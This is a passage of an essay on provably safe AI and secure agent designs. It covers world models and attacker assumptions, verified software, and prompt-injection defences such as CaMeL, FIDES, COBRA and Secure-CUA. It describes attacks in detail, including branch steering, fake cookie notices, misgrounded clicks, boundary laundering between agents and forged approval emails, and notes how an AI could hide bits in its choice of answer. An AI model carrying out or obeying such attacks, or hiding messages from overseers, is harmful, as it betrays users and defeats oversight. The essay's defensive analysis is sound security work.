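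The definition allows a cautious $m$. A world model can contain a set of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier then has to check the specification for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for modelling people, who are too complex to predict. It can also be used to model attackers. If the world model allows the meter to show any number, the verifier has to assume the plant's lowest flow, say 800 litres per second, and can approve no more than 3,200 milligrams of disinfectant per second. At a flow of 1,200, the water then gets at most 2.7 milligrams per litre, which may be less than the operators want, but a false reading can no longer cause an overdose. The guarantee now depends on the flow staying above 800, and an attacker can break that assumption by closing a valve upstream.

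Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from Level 0, where there is no world model, to Level 5, where none is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. A Level 5 guarantee would make no assumptions about the world for an attacker to break. The waterworks can't have such a guarantee, because any dose above zero exceeds the limit if the flow is low enough.

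For software, the world model includes a description of the attacker. In one example, an AI translates programs from C into Rust and proves that the result lacks certain security holes. Its world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a threat model. The proof does not cover an attacker with an ability that the threat model leaves out.

### Rare cases and chosen cases

A certificate can also give a probability instead of a certainty. Suppose the world model is wrong at any given step with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and a proof shows that the AI stays safe for $n$ steps according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the AI should then stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

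$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $n$ is 10,000, this comes to about 99%.

That figure depends on whether an attacker causes the errors. Let $B$ be the set of situations in which the world model is wrong, and let $P(B)\le\varepsilon$ be the chance that one of them arises at a given step without an attacker. An attacker replaces $P$ with a different distribution, $Q$, and a small $P(B)$ does not limit $Q(B)$. An attacker who knows one situation in $B$ and can bring it about can make $Q(B)=1$. A weaker attacker, who can make each situation at most $k$ times as likely as it would otherwise be, is limited to $Q(B)\le k\varepsilon$. Over many steps, even an error rate of $k\varepsilon$ is enough to break the guarantee.

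| Who produces the situations | Chance per step that the world model is wrong | Guaranteed chance of safety over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | at most 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Attacker who can make any situation 1,000 times as likely | at most 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Attacker who can produce a known bad situation at will | up to 1 | 0% |

The last column gives lower bounds, so 0% does not mean that harm is certain.

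The assumptions behind a safety claim can fail even when nobody is malicious. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car completes a million test miles without its driver stepping in, and its makers infer a failure rate below one in a million miles. If other drivers then learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, that inference may no longer hold.

Some probabilistic guarantees still hold against an attacker. If a system picks a 128-bit cryptographic key at random and keeps it secret, each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, however skilled the attacker is. An attacker making a trillion guesses a second for a billion years has about one chance in ten billion of finding the key. The probability holds because the attacker can't influence the random draw, which happens inside the system. To do better than guessing, the attacker has to steal the key or find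 a flaw in how the system uses it. The waterworks lacks this protection because its $\varepsilon$ describes meters and valves that other people can tamper with.

### Making harm physically impossible

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a more ambitious proposal, modeled on cryptography. They assume that the adversary may be a superintelligent AI, or a person using one. They argue that no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so the adversary's intelligence no longer matters if the machines that could cause harm are physically unable to act without a proof that the action is safe. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark used "provable" to mean that the laws of physics rule out the harm, as opposed to the weak sense in which someone persuades a judge.

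The proposal starts with *proof-carrying code*, programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Special hardware would run only such programs. Other secure hardware, which Tegmark and Omohundro call *provable contracts*, would check formal conditions before a physical action such as a drone's take-off or DNA synthesis. A terrorist group trying to make and spread a virus would then face a barrier at every stage. The design software would block the virus, the data centre would not run uncertified software, and the DNA synthesiser and the drone would each require a proof that the group did not have.

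An untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The proof checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, can be written in about 300 lines of Python. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the program or its proof.

Even then, the AI may be able to misuse its choice of answer. If 1,024 answers all satisfy the specification, the AI can pass on $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of information, perhaps to an accomplice, by choosing among them. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have suggested also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

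Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation consistent with some axioms has a proof from those axioms. A safety property without a proof must therefore fail in at least one such situation, and they expect that a powerful, malicious AI will find it. But if the axioms leave out a fact that keeps the real machine safe, the machine may never be able to reach that situation. It is worse when a proof exists but an attacker alters the machine so that one of the axioms is no longer true of it.

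Several premises of the argument are open to that kind of attack. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss most of them themselves, many as research problems.

| Premise | What could make it false | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| The specification rules out the harm | A harmful action that meets the specification | Starting with properties that are easy to specify |
| The hardware works as designed | A flaw that someone adds during manufacture | Protected manufacturing, and chips designed for inspection |
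| The sensors are accurate | A hacked camera with an altered video stream | Several sensors, checked against one another |
| The device detects tampering | A physical attack that its sensors miss | Proofs that cover every physically possible attack |
| Nobody abuses the power to change the rules | Persuasion, bribery or blackmail | Formal procedures for changing them, such as votes |
| Dangerous programs have nowhere else to run | Powerful hardware without a proof checker | A global industry standard |

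The first premise can fail even for a very simple specification. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password meets that condition. They also repeat a well-known story that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years. The US Air Force has denied it, but the story illustrates the problem, because a proof that no missile launches without the right code would be just as valid with that code as with any other.

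For the proof-checking hardware, they hope for a design that is provably safe against "specified levels of attack". They concede that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device. The device could respond to tampering by erasing its cryptographic keys, so that an attacker gains nothing by capturing it, but an attacker who only wants to disable it could then trigger the erasure on purpose. However well such hardware resists tampering, somebody has to specify the level of attack that the proof covers.

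The argument therefore assumes a limit on the adversary's reach, however intelligent the adversary is. This seems like a better assumption than a limit on intelligence, because nobody knows how to bound the ingenuity of a future AI, whereas guards and inspectors can help control who gets near a chip. But a superintelligent adversary would presumably also be better at recruiting insiders, so its reach depends partly on its intelligence.

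### Can anyone write the world model?

A common objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody can represent enough of the physical world in symbols. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 covered the program's internal logic, but not the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about four-fifths of that risk.

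The objection is stronger for biology. Critics argue that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, estimated that provably safe DNA synthesis would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

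Supporters reply that a world model can be true without being precise. For example, a model in which the temperature stays below 50 degrees is accurate if the real temperature does, even though the model doesn't specify the exact temperature. For viruses, they suggest refusing any sequence that encodes a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This check doesn't require simulating a body, but they admit it would also block some useful gene therapies.

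This reply holds for what the check tests. But "cannot enter a human cell in this way" is a much narrower claim than "cannot harm a human", and someone who knows the rule will look for a harmful sequence that complies with it. The supporters could widen the rule each time such a sequence is found, but this would also block more useful research. The waterworks made the same tradeoff when its verifier stopped using the meter.

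Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if the danger is real, good enough world models must be possible. The AI systems that people fear most are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and such a system would need an accurate world model. But an attacker's model only has to be accurate along the route of the attack, whereas a safety proof needs a model that is accurate along every route the attacker might take, which is a much larger task.

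*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories are accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay inside them. This seems right, and attackers rarely need new physics. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a capacitor hidden on a chip. A rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door. Textbook physics explains the capacitor, but a model that treats the chip as pure logic leaves it out.

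Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spend their time directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why they think it won't.

Proponents reply that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that writing them into a world model at least lets outsiders challenge them. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In the code-translation example, the threat model is part of the world model, so researchers would have to do the work that Hatfield-Dodds wants anyway. The proof then shows exactly which of the listed assumptions the guarantee needs, but it can't show which assumptions are missing from the list.

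He also objects that modern AI models have far too many weights for verification tools to handle. That matters less here, because the verifier can check each proposed action instead of the weights. But this does restrict where the approach can work. In a reply to the critics, one supporter conceded that it does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She thought electricity grids and supply chains were more promising, because engineers already have good models of them.

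### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Since a world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring for signs of error while the system runs, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Switching the AI off is not always enough, because a self-driving car at full speed still needs something to steer it. They would also certify a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state.

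At the waterworks, a second sensor could measure the chlorine downstream. Under the world model, the level can't exceed 4 milligrams per litre, so a reading of 7.84 would show that an assumption had failed, and a simple controller could then switch to a low fixed dose.

The *black-box simplex architecture* makes verification easier in such cases. The verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over after the next couple of steps, not that the AI's actions are safe indefinitely. If the check fails, the backup takes over at once. The guarantee depends on an accurate short-term forecast and a working backup, so both belong to the trusted base.

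Runtime monitoring is useful even to people who believe the guarantee, although one critic has argued that it would then be pointless. Hansson argues for keeping the *Titanic*'s lifeboats because the calculation that makes them look unnecessary may be wrong, and the reasoning behind a safety guarantee may be wrong too. Designers can also use the list of assumptions to decide what the monitor should measure.

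But a monitor is active safety, and it depends on its own assumptions about the environment. An attacker who controls both the flow meter and the chlorine sensor can make the chlorine sensor show 3.9. The hypothetical attacker in the Sandia microreactor study used the same method, reporting false drum positions. An attacker who wants to interrupt the service can also make a correct system look faulty, so that the backup repeatedly takes over. The monitor helps most when the sensors it uses are harder to reach than the ones it checks.

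### What happened to verified software

Operating systems provide better evidence than the waterworks, because people have been running verified ones for years. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires, and for some processors they extended the proof to the binary code. They report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed the C proof in 2009. The proof is a serious obstacle to an attacker who can only run their own program on seL4, because it covers any request the program makes of the kernel.

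seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the guarantee leaves to others. The kernel contains about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code for ARM processors, and the proof takes them to be correct. Another 1,200 lines or so start the kernel up, and the current proof begins only after they have finished. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.

Some of these assumptions matter more under attack than in normal use. Certain devices, such as network cards, can write to memory directly, bypassing the processor. The proof holds only if such devices are absent or do not misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel, so an attacker who takes over one of them could get around even a kernel that contains no mistakes. The proof that secrets do not leak covers the storage inside the kernel through which information could pass, but not *timing channels*,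 in which one program learns something from how long another takes. Timing channels rarely reveal anything useful by accident, but an attacker can repeat the measurement until they do.

The developers advise readers who worry about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead. They reasonably argue that a short list of assumptions is a strength, because an auditor can concentrate on a few specific items instead of reading many thousands of lines of code.

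*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested how well such assumptions hold. A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which have to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. The researchers examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code each. They read the code, fed the systems disrupted network traffic and files, and looked for bugs they knew from unverified systems.

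They found 16 bugs, but none in the distributed protocols, even though they spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs. By contrast, even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A client's request could smuggle in another command |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could pass an incorrect program |
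| Specification | 2 | The specification did not ensure that each request takes effect exactly once |

The *shim layer* is unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The buggy components were typically only a few hundred lines long, but the proofs depended on them. In Verdi, the shim layer assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, so the server crashed when part of a request arrived on its own. In Chapar, a duplicate network packet could make the server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one.

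Fonseca and colleagues studied reliability, but their list of bug triggers is also useful for studying attacks. Client input alone could trigger two of the 11 shim-layer bugs. One let a client hide a second command inside the name of a stored item, after which the server returned wrong values. The other could hang the server and corrupt its storage. Three more bugs needed only a request that arrived in pieces, a duplicate packet or a lost packet, all of which anyone who can interfere with the network can cause. An outsider without access to the server machines could therefore trigger at least five of the 11 bugs.

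*Paxos* is a family of protocols by which computers agree on a shared record. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) says Fonseca's team found bugs in formal specifications and proofs, not in the protocols. The study found no protocol bugs, but the rest of that description doesn't fit it well, since 11 of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, ordinary code that no proof covered. A defender could not have removed those 11 with better proofs of the same components. Developers would have to verify the shim layer as well, or test it. Fonseca's team built a testing toolkit for the boundaries of the verified code that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

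### Safeguarded AI and the missing assumptions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop guaranteed safe AI. Part of the programme funds researchers to create a language for writing world models. The language is meant to combine ordinary probabilities with cases where nobody can say how likely each possibility is, as a model of an attacker must.

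Such a language would make assumptions easier to write down and audit, but it can't by itself show that a guarantee survives an attack. Critics have asked supporters for a demonstration project. A convincing one would include a real task and people trying to make the world model false.

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and AI systems have become far better at writing them since 2023. This progress helps with the verifier and could make verified shim layers practical, but it doesn't protect a flow meter from attack.

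Today's world models are of limited help. Jie Zou, who studies safety assurance at the University of York, wrote in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) that they are good at learning statistical patterns and predicting what comes next, but that the assumptions and limits behind a safety claim often remain outside the model. For example, an autonomous car's makers may have validated it for certain levels of visibility and sensor quality. On the road, the car has to detect when those conditions no longer hold and work out what that means for safe driving.

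Zou also distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A statistical model may have learned that collisions are more common in fog. Developers can infer little from this about an attacker who blinds one camera on a clear day, because the training data may contain no examples of a blinded camera in clear weather.

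## Do secure agent designs hold when the attacker writes what the agent reads?

AI *agents* are language models that can use tools such as an inbox, a calendar or a web browser. They routinely read text from strangers, so an attacker can try to mislead an email assistant just by sending it an email. Developers can't assume that all of this text is honest, which means a safety claim about an agent is only useful if it holds whatever the text contains.

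Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it must work on as a single stream of text. If an email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Web developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model obey one kind of text while only processing another.

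Many developers train a second model to detect injections. Willison considers this inadequate even if the detector catches 99% of them, because an attacker who writes 500 different emails can expect about five to get through. Designers of secure agents assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they build the surrounding software to limit what a fooled model can do.

### How CaMeL sends an email

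In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A *privileged* model receives only the user's request and decides which tools to use. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts something, the privileged model receives a label for it, such as "address 1", instead of the text.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), pointed out a gap in this scheme. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't make the agent use a different tool, but may be able to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent would then send the document to the attacker while still following its planned steps.

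Their own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by adding a third component, an interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it. The privileged model, or planner, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against a policy on which values the tool may receive. The tags are called capabilities, and CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning".

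In Willison's example, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner writes three steps without seeing the email.

| Step | Result | What the interpreter records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | The email's text | The text is untrusted |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | One email address | The address comes from untrusted text, so it is untrusted too |
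| Send the reminder to that address | A sent email, or a question to the user | The policy allows only recipients that the user trusts |

Now suppose an attacker wrote the latest email, and the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The program still has three steps and still sends one message, whose wording the planner fixed in advance. Because the address came from an untrusted email and is not among the user's trusted contacts, the interpreter requires the user's approval before sending. If the user approves without checking the address, the attacker learns that there is a meeting tomorrow.

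The program's steps stay the same whatever text the email contains. In the terms of the conditional guarantee, an attacker who controls only what the agent reads cannot leave $E$, whatever they write. The trusted base includes the planner, the interpreter, the policies, the tools and the user's request. It excludes the quarantined model, because the designers assume an attacker may control its answers completely.

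Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks and an unprotected agent solved 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the two results comparable and says CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

### What the guarantee leaves out

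CaMeL's main guarantee is *control-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. It doesn't protect the contents of a step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Someone who can add an entry to the calendar can't change the recipient, but can make the email say that the user has resigned, even though the agent follows its plan.

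The policies protect the contents only as well as they are written. Debenedetti and colleagues admit that users have to specify and maintain them, and that people who must approve too many actions stop paying attention. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds it hard to think through such policies himself. He also mentions a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Approval requests are procedural safeguards, which Hendershot ranks as usually the least reliable kind, and an attacker can choose when to trigger a request.

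The guarantee also depends on the user's request being safe, because the planner trusts it. If the user pastes in a paragraph from an attacker's website, the attacker's text reaches the planner directly. The guarantee depends on the interpreter being correct, too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python with a language designed for security, because some Python features, such as those that let programs inspect and change themselves, make it hard to be sure what a program will do. Similarly, when Fonseca's team studied verified software, they found most of the bugs in the unverified code around the proofs.

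### Labels and design patterns

CaMeL's planner commits to a whole program before the agent reads anything. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose one step at a time. It uses *information-flow control*, in which every value carries labels for how far to trust it and who may see it, and anything computed from several values takes on the strictest of their labels. When a tool returns something less trustworthy than what the planner has seen so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can therefore adapt as the work proceeds without reading untrusted text.

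The guarantee then depends on correct labels. If an attacker's text is mistakenly labeled "trusted", the guarantee no longer covers it. AgentDojo has no labels, so the FIDES researchers had to infer them from the task descriptions and decide which data to trust. A company that deploys such a system has to do the same for every folder, inbox and website.

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs and used CaMeL as the example of the fifth. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

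| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get a listed action chosen, if they can write the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
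| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values by name only | Change the value behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change data, and choose among the program's branches |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that comes before the deletion |

The action selector pattern comes closest to inherent safety. A customer service chatbot that can only send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings can't issue a refund, however persuasive the request. The map-reduce pattern limits an attacker almost as tightly. When an agent collects this month's invoices, an attacker who plants a malicious file can at most get it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a fake one. Less restrictive patterns let the agent do more useful work,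 but they also let an attacker influence more of what it does.

### Eight paths, but not a ninth

Because a CaMeL planner can't see the data, it often has to write down in advance what to do in each case. Suppose a purchasing assistant handles emails about an order. Its program uses the quarantined model to answer three yes-or-no questions about an email. If the email contains an invoice, the program files it. If the goods have shipped, it updates the order's status. If the supplier has cancelled, it orders the same goods from a second supplier that the user has named. The program therefore has $2^3=8$ possible paths, from doing nothing to taking all three actions.

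An attacker who writes the email can choose which of the eight approved paths the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. The attacker can't add a ninth path, such as one that transfers money, because the program has no step that does that. The worst possible outcome is therefore that of the most harmful approved path, which here is probably a duplicate order. A user who can't accept that risk can remove the step that places the order or require confirmation for it.

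The attacker may also influence the data that a path uses. If the program takes the order number from the email, for instance, a false cancellation could duplicate the company's largest order instead of the one the user had in mind. Write $P$ for the set of approved paths, $D_p$ for the data that the policies allow on path $p$, and $h(p,d)$ for the resulting harm. The bound is then

$$\text{harm}\;\le\;\max_{p\in P}\;\max_{d\in D_p}\;h(p,d).$$

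The planner fixes $P$, and the policies restrict $D_p$. With no policies, the bound can be very high even for a short plan.

A person can check eight paths, but the number of paths can grow quickly as a plan gains branches. On AgentDojo, the average plan has 3.7 branches, and about 79% of them depend on values inside the plan, not on anything the agent has read. Plans for operating a computer through its screen have about 40 branches. Leaving loops aside, a program with 40 two-way branches has at least 41 paths and at most $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Nobody can review a trillion paths, so the designer needs limits that apply to all of them.

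### Agents that use a screen

A *computer-use agent* looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Foerster and colleagues found that screens are predictable enough for an isolated planner to direct this work, even though it has to choose what to click without seeing the screen. The planner writes a program that repeatedly uses a quarantined vision model to identify what is on the screen, checks the result against the planner's predictions, and only then acts. About half of a typical plan consists of fallbacks that don't run.

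The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently do without protection, the protected version succeeded on 57% with five attempts and 28% with one. UI-TARS, a smaller open model, scored 24% on the full benchmark without protection. With protection, its results work out at about 22% with one attempt per task. The researchers report an improvement to 29%, but that figure allows three attempts. Protection seems to reduce the large model's success rate a lot and the small model's only slightly.

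Another test replaced CaMeL with FIDES on the 60 tasks in the UI-TARS set. With five attempts, the two designs solved about the same share, 67% and 65%. But FIDES used almost 30 times as many tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) as the unprotected agent, while CaMeL used less than twice as many. FIDES calls the planner at every step with the whole history, while CaMeL calls it once.

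Foerster and colleagues deliberately left out CaMeL's policies so that they were testing control-flow integrity alone. A policy for a screen is also hard to write, because "send an email" always means the same thing, but a click at a given position might close a window or confirm a bank transfer. They built two branch-steering attacks. In one, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Nearly every web plan includes a step to dismiss such notices, so the attacker needed to know very little about the user's request. In the other, small changes to an advertisement's pixels misled the vision model. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model. The comparison caught the fake cookie notice in simple banner advertisements but missed it in more elaborate ones, and the second model could not reliably tell fake notices from real ones without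 disrupting ordinary tasks. The pixel attack got past the second model even when the researchers made that model strict enough to raise many false alarms.

Later in 2026, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues presented COBRA, a system that limits every path at once, in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Before the agent reads anything, the planner limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may send. A program between the browser and the internet checks the web requests that clicks produce against these limits, without trying to interpret the clicks themselves. COBRA checks calls to other tools against the same limits. For instance, the purchasing assistant's planner could restrict the reorder branch to the original goods and quantity.

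To test COBRA, the researchers wrote 101 tasks in nine domains, from bank transfers to drug doses. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with an isolated planner but no limits on its branches. None succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the second agent's performance on tasks without an attack.

The 0% result is good evidence that COBRA enforces its limits, but weaker evidence that the limits are right, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action violated the limits in force at that point. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate enforcing a policy from choosing the right one. Its agent uses a diffusion language model, which drafts a whole answer and refines it repeatedly, and software applies a policy at every refinement. No attacks succeeded when the researchers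 supplied a correct policy for each task, but when a language model chose the policy, the protection depended on that choice.

By default, COBRA can restrict only which websites the agent visits. It can restrict what the agent does on a site only if the user has approved a description of that site's operations. It doesn't cover actions that never produce a web request or a tool call, such as deleting a file on the user's own disk. Zingrillo and colleagues assume that the attacker can't adapt to the plan the agent is following, whereas the earlier study allowed an attacker who could roughly predict it. In tests on four older sets of attacks, COBRA stopped all 1,259 attacks that fell within its threat model, but another 53 fell outside it.

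### The right plan and the wrong button

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, found a gap in the computer-use version of CaMeL that doesn't involve branches. They had the agent upvote a particular forum post. Its program used a vision model to locate the upvote button, then clicked the position the model returned. They placed misleading content on the page, and the model returned the position of the downvote button on a different post. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted that post.

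The attack left the program unchanged, and the agent followed the intended branch. The path bound doesn't help here, because anyone who works out the harm of the path "click the upvote button" assumes that the agent will click the upvote button. Choudhary and colleagues call this assumption *grounding integrity*. Let $a$ be the intended action, $d$ the control it should act on, and $o^T$ and $o^U$ the trusted and untrusted parts of the screen. Grounding integrity requires that

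$$\text{for every } o^U:\quad \text{Target}\bigl[\text{Ground}(a,(o^T,o^U))\bigr]=d,$$

where Ground turns the action into mouse and keyboard commands, and Target is the control that those commands actually reach. The program's designers had treated the vision model as untrusted when it answered questions, but still relied on it to aim the mouse. For that purpose it belonged to the trusted base, even though it was reading the attacker's content.

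COBRA would probably have blocked the downvote if it had an approved description of the forum's operations, since upvoting and downvoting produce different requests. With only a list of permitted websites, it would have allowed the downvote, because both buttons are on the same site.

Secure-CUA covers the untrusted parts of the screen, such as reviews, messages and advertisements, with labelled placeholders before the screen reaches the model that chooses the next action or the model that aims the mouse. If the task needs something from a covered area, the agent first writes a small program that fixes what to ask and how the answer may be used, and a separate model then reads that area. For example, when an agent has to copy a customer's review into a product description, the review can determine the text it types but not the field it types into. The agent writes a new program for each action,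 so it can adapt when the page changes.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that if each step has these protections, so does any finite sequence of steps, even against an attacker who adapts along the way. The proof assumes that the site's developer is trustworthy and that the masking covers everything an attacker controls. People currently write the masking rules by hand, so if a site adds a new type of comment box and nobody updates the rules, an attacker can write in a part of the screen that the models treat as trusted.

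On 400 web tasks, each run five times with each of three current models, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.6% of the time and an unprotected agent 55.1%, but Secure-CUA took about three times as long. The adapted CaMeL succeeded 13.2% of the time, though its planner was always the older GPT-5, which may explain part of the difference. None of the 6,000 Secure-CUA runs included an attacker. The researchers reasoned that the design blocks the attacks, so the case for its security depends on the proof and its assumptions. Nobody has yet reported a serious attempt to break the masking.

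### One agent's data is another's request

Companies increasingly connect several agents, with one assigning work to the others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a system is secure if each agent uses CaMeL. They built a system with a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague named Julie over Slack.

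The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans, because neither planner saw the data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. A CaMeL agent treats its user's request as trusted, and the messaging agent's user was the coordinator. The messaging agent's planner therefore treated the instruction planted in the summary as part of a legitimate request. Its program sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address.

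The design depended on requests containing only what a trusted person wrote. That was a reasonable assumption for a single agent with a human user, but the designers of the larger system made it false when they put another agent in the user's place. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, so that untrusted values stay untrusted when they pass from one agent to the next.

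On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These averages are a poor basis for deciding whether multi-CaMeL is worth the loss of usefulness, because most of the benchmark's attacks did not target the boundary between agents. An attacker who knows about that boundary will target it, just as an attacker who knows of a situation in which a world model is wrong will try to create that situation. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies here too, and a rule against sending applicants' data to outsiders might have stopped the email.

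### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that designs like CaMeL address a shrinking part of the problem. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, and a design that stops the email from influencing the agent's actions will block genuine approvals along with false ones.

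In the formal argument, an action is appropriate in one situation but harmful in another that an attacker has made look the same. If the agent has exactly the same information in both, it must act with the same probability $p$ in both, so it carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the legitimate action with probability $1-p$. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half.

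Suppose an agent receives 1,000 emails requesting payment, each claiming that the payment was approved. Ten of the claims are false, and the agent can't tell which. Paying every request would send money to ten fraudsters, refusing every request would turn away 990 honest people, and paying a random half would send money to about five fraudsters and turn away about 495 honest people. If the agent can look up approvals in the company's records and finds 900 of the 990 genuine ones, it can pay those and refuse the rest. No fraudster then gets money, and only 90 honest people have to ask again. This works only if the attacker can't write to the records.

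Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this kind of verification removes the dilemma wherever it is available, and that they haven't proved that every agent faces such a pair of situations. The theorem therefore proves less than the paper's title suggests. An attacker wins, or an honest user loses, where an agent has to act on a claim that it can't check and that an attacker could have made up, a problem people also have with forged letters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such pairs of situations to become more common as agents become more autonomous.

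Experiments show that current models judge such claims badly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave email assistants tasks that did not authorise sending anything, such as summarising an inbox. Another model then rewrote an attacking email up to 15 times in each of three series, with feedback after every try. The assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, eventually sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most of the successful attacks forged an earlier message from the user. The best of these emails also worked, unchanged, on other companies' models 63% to 93% of the time.

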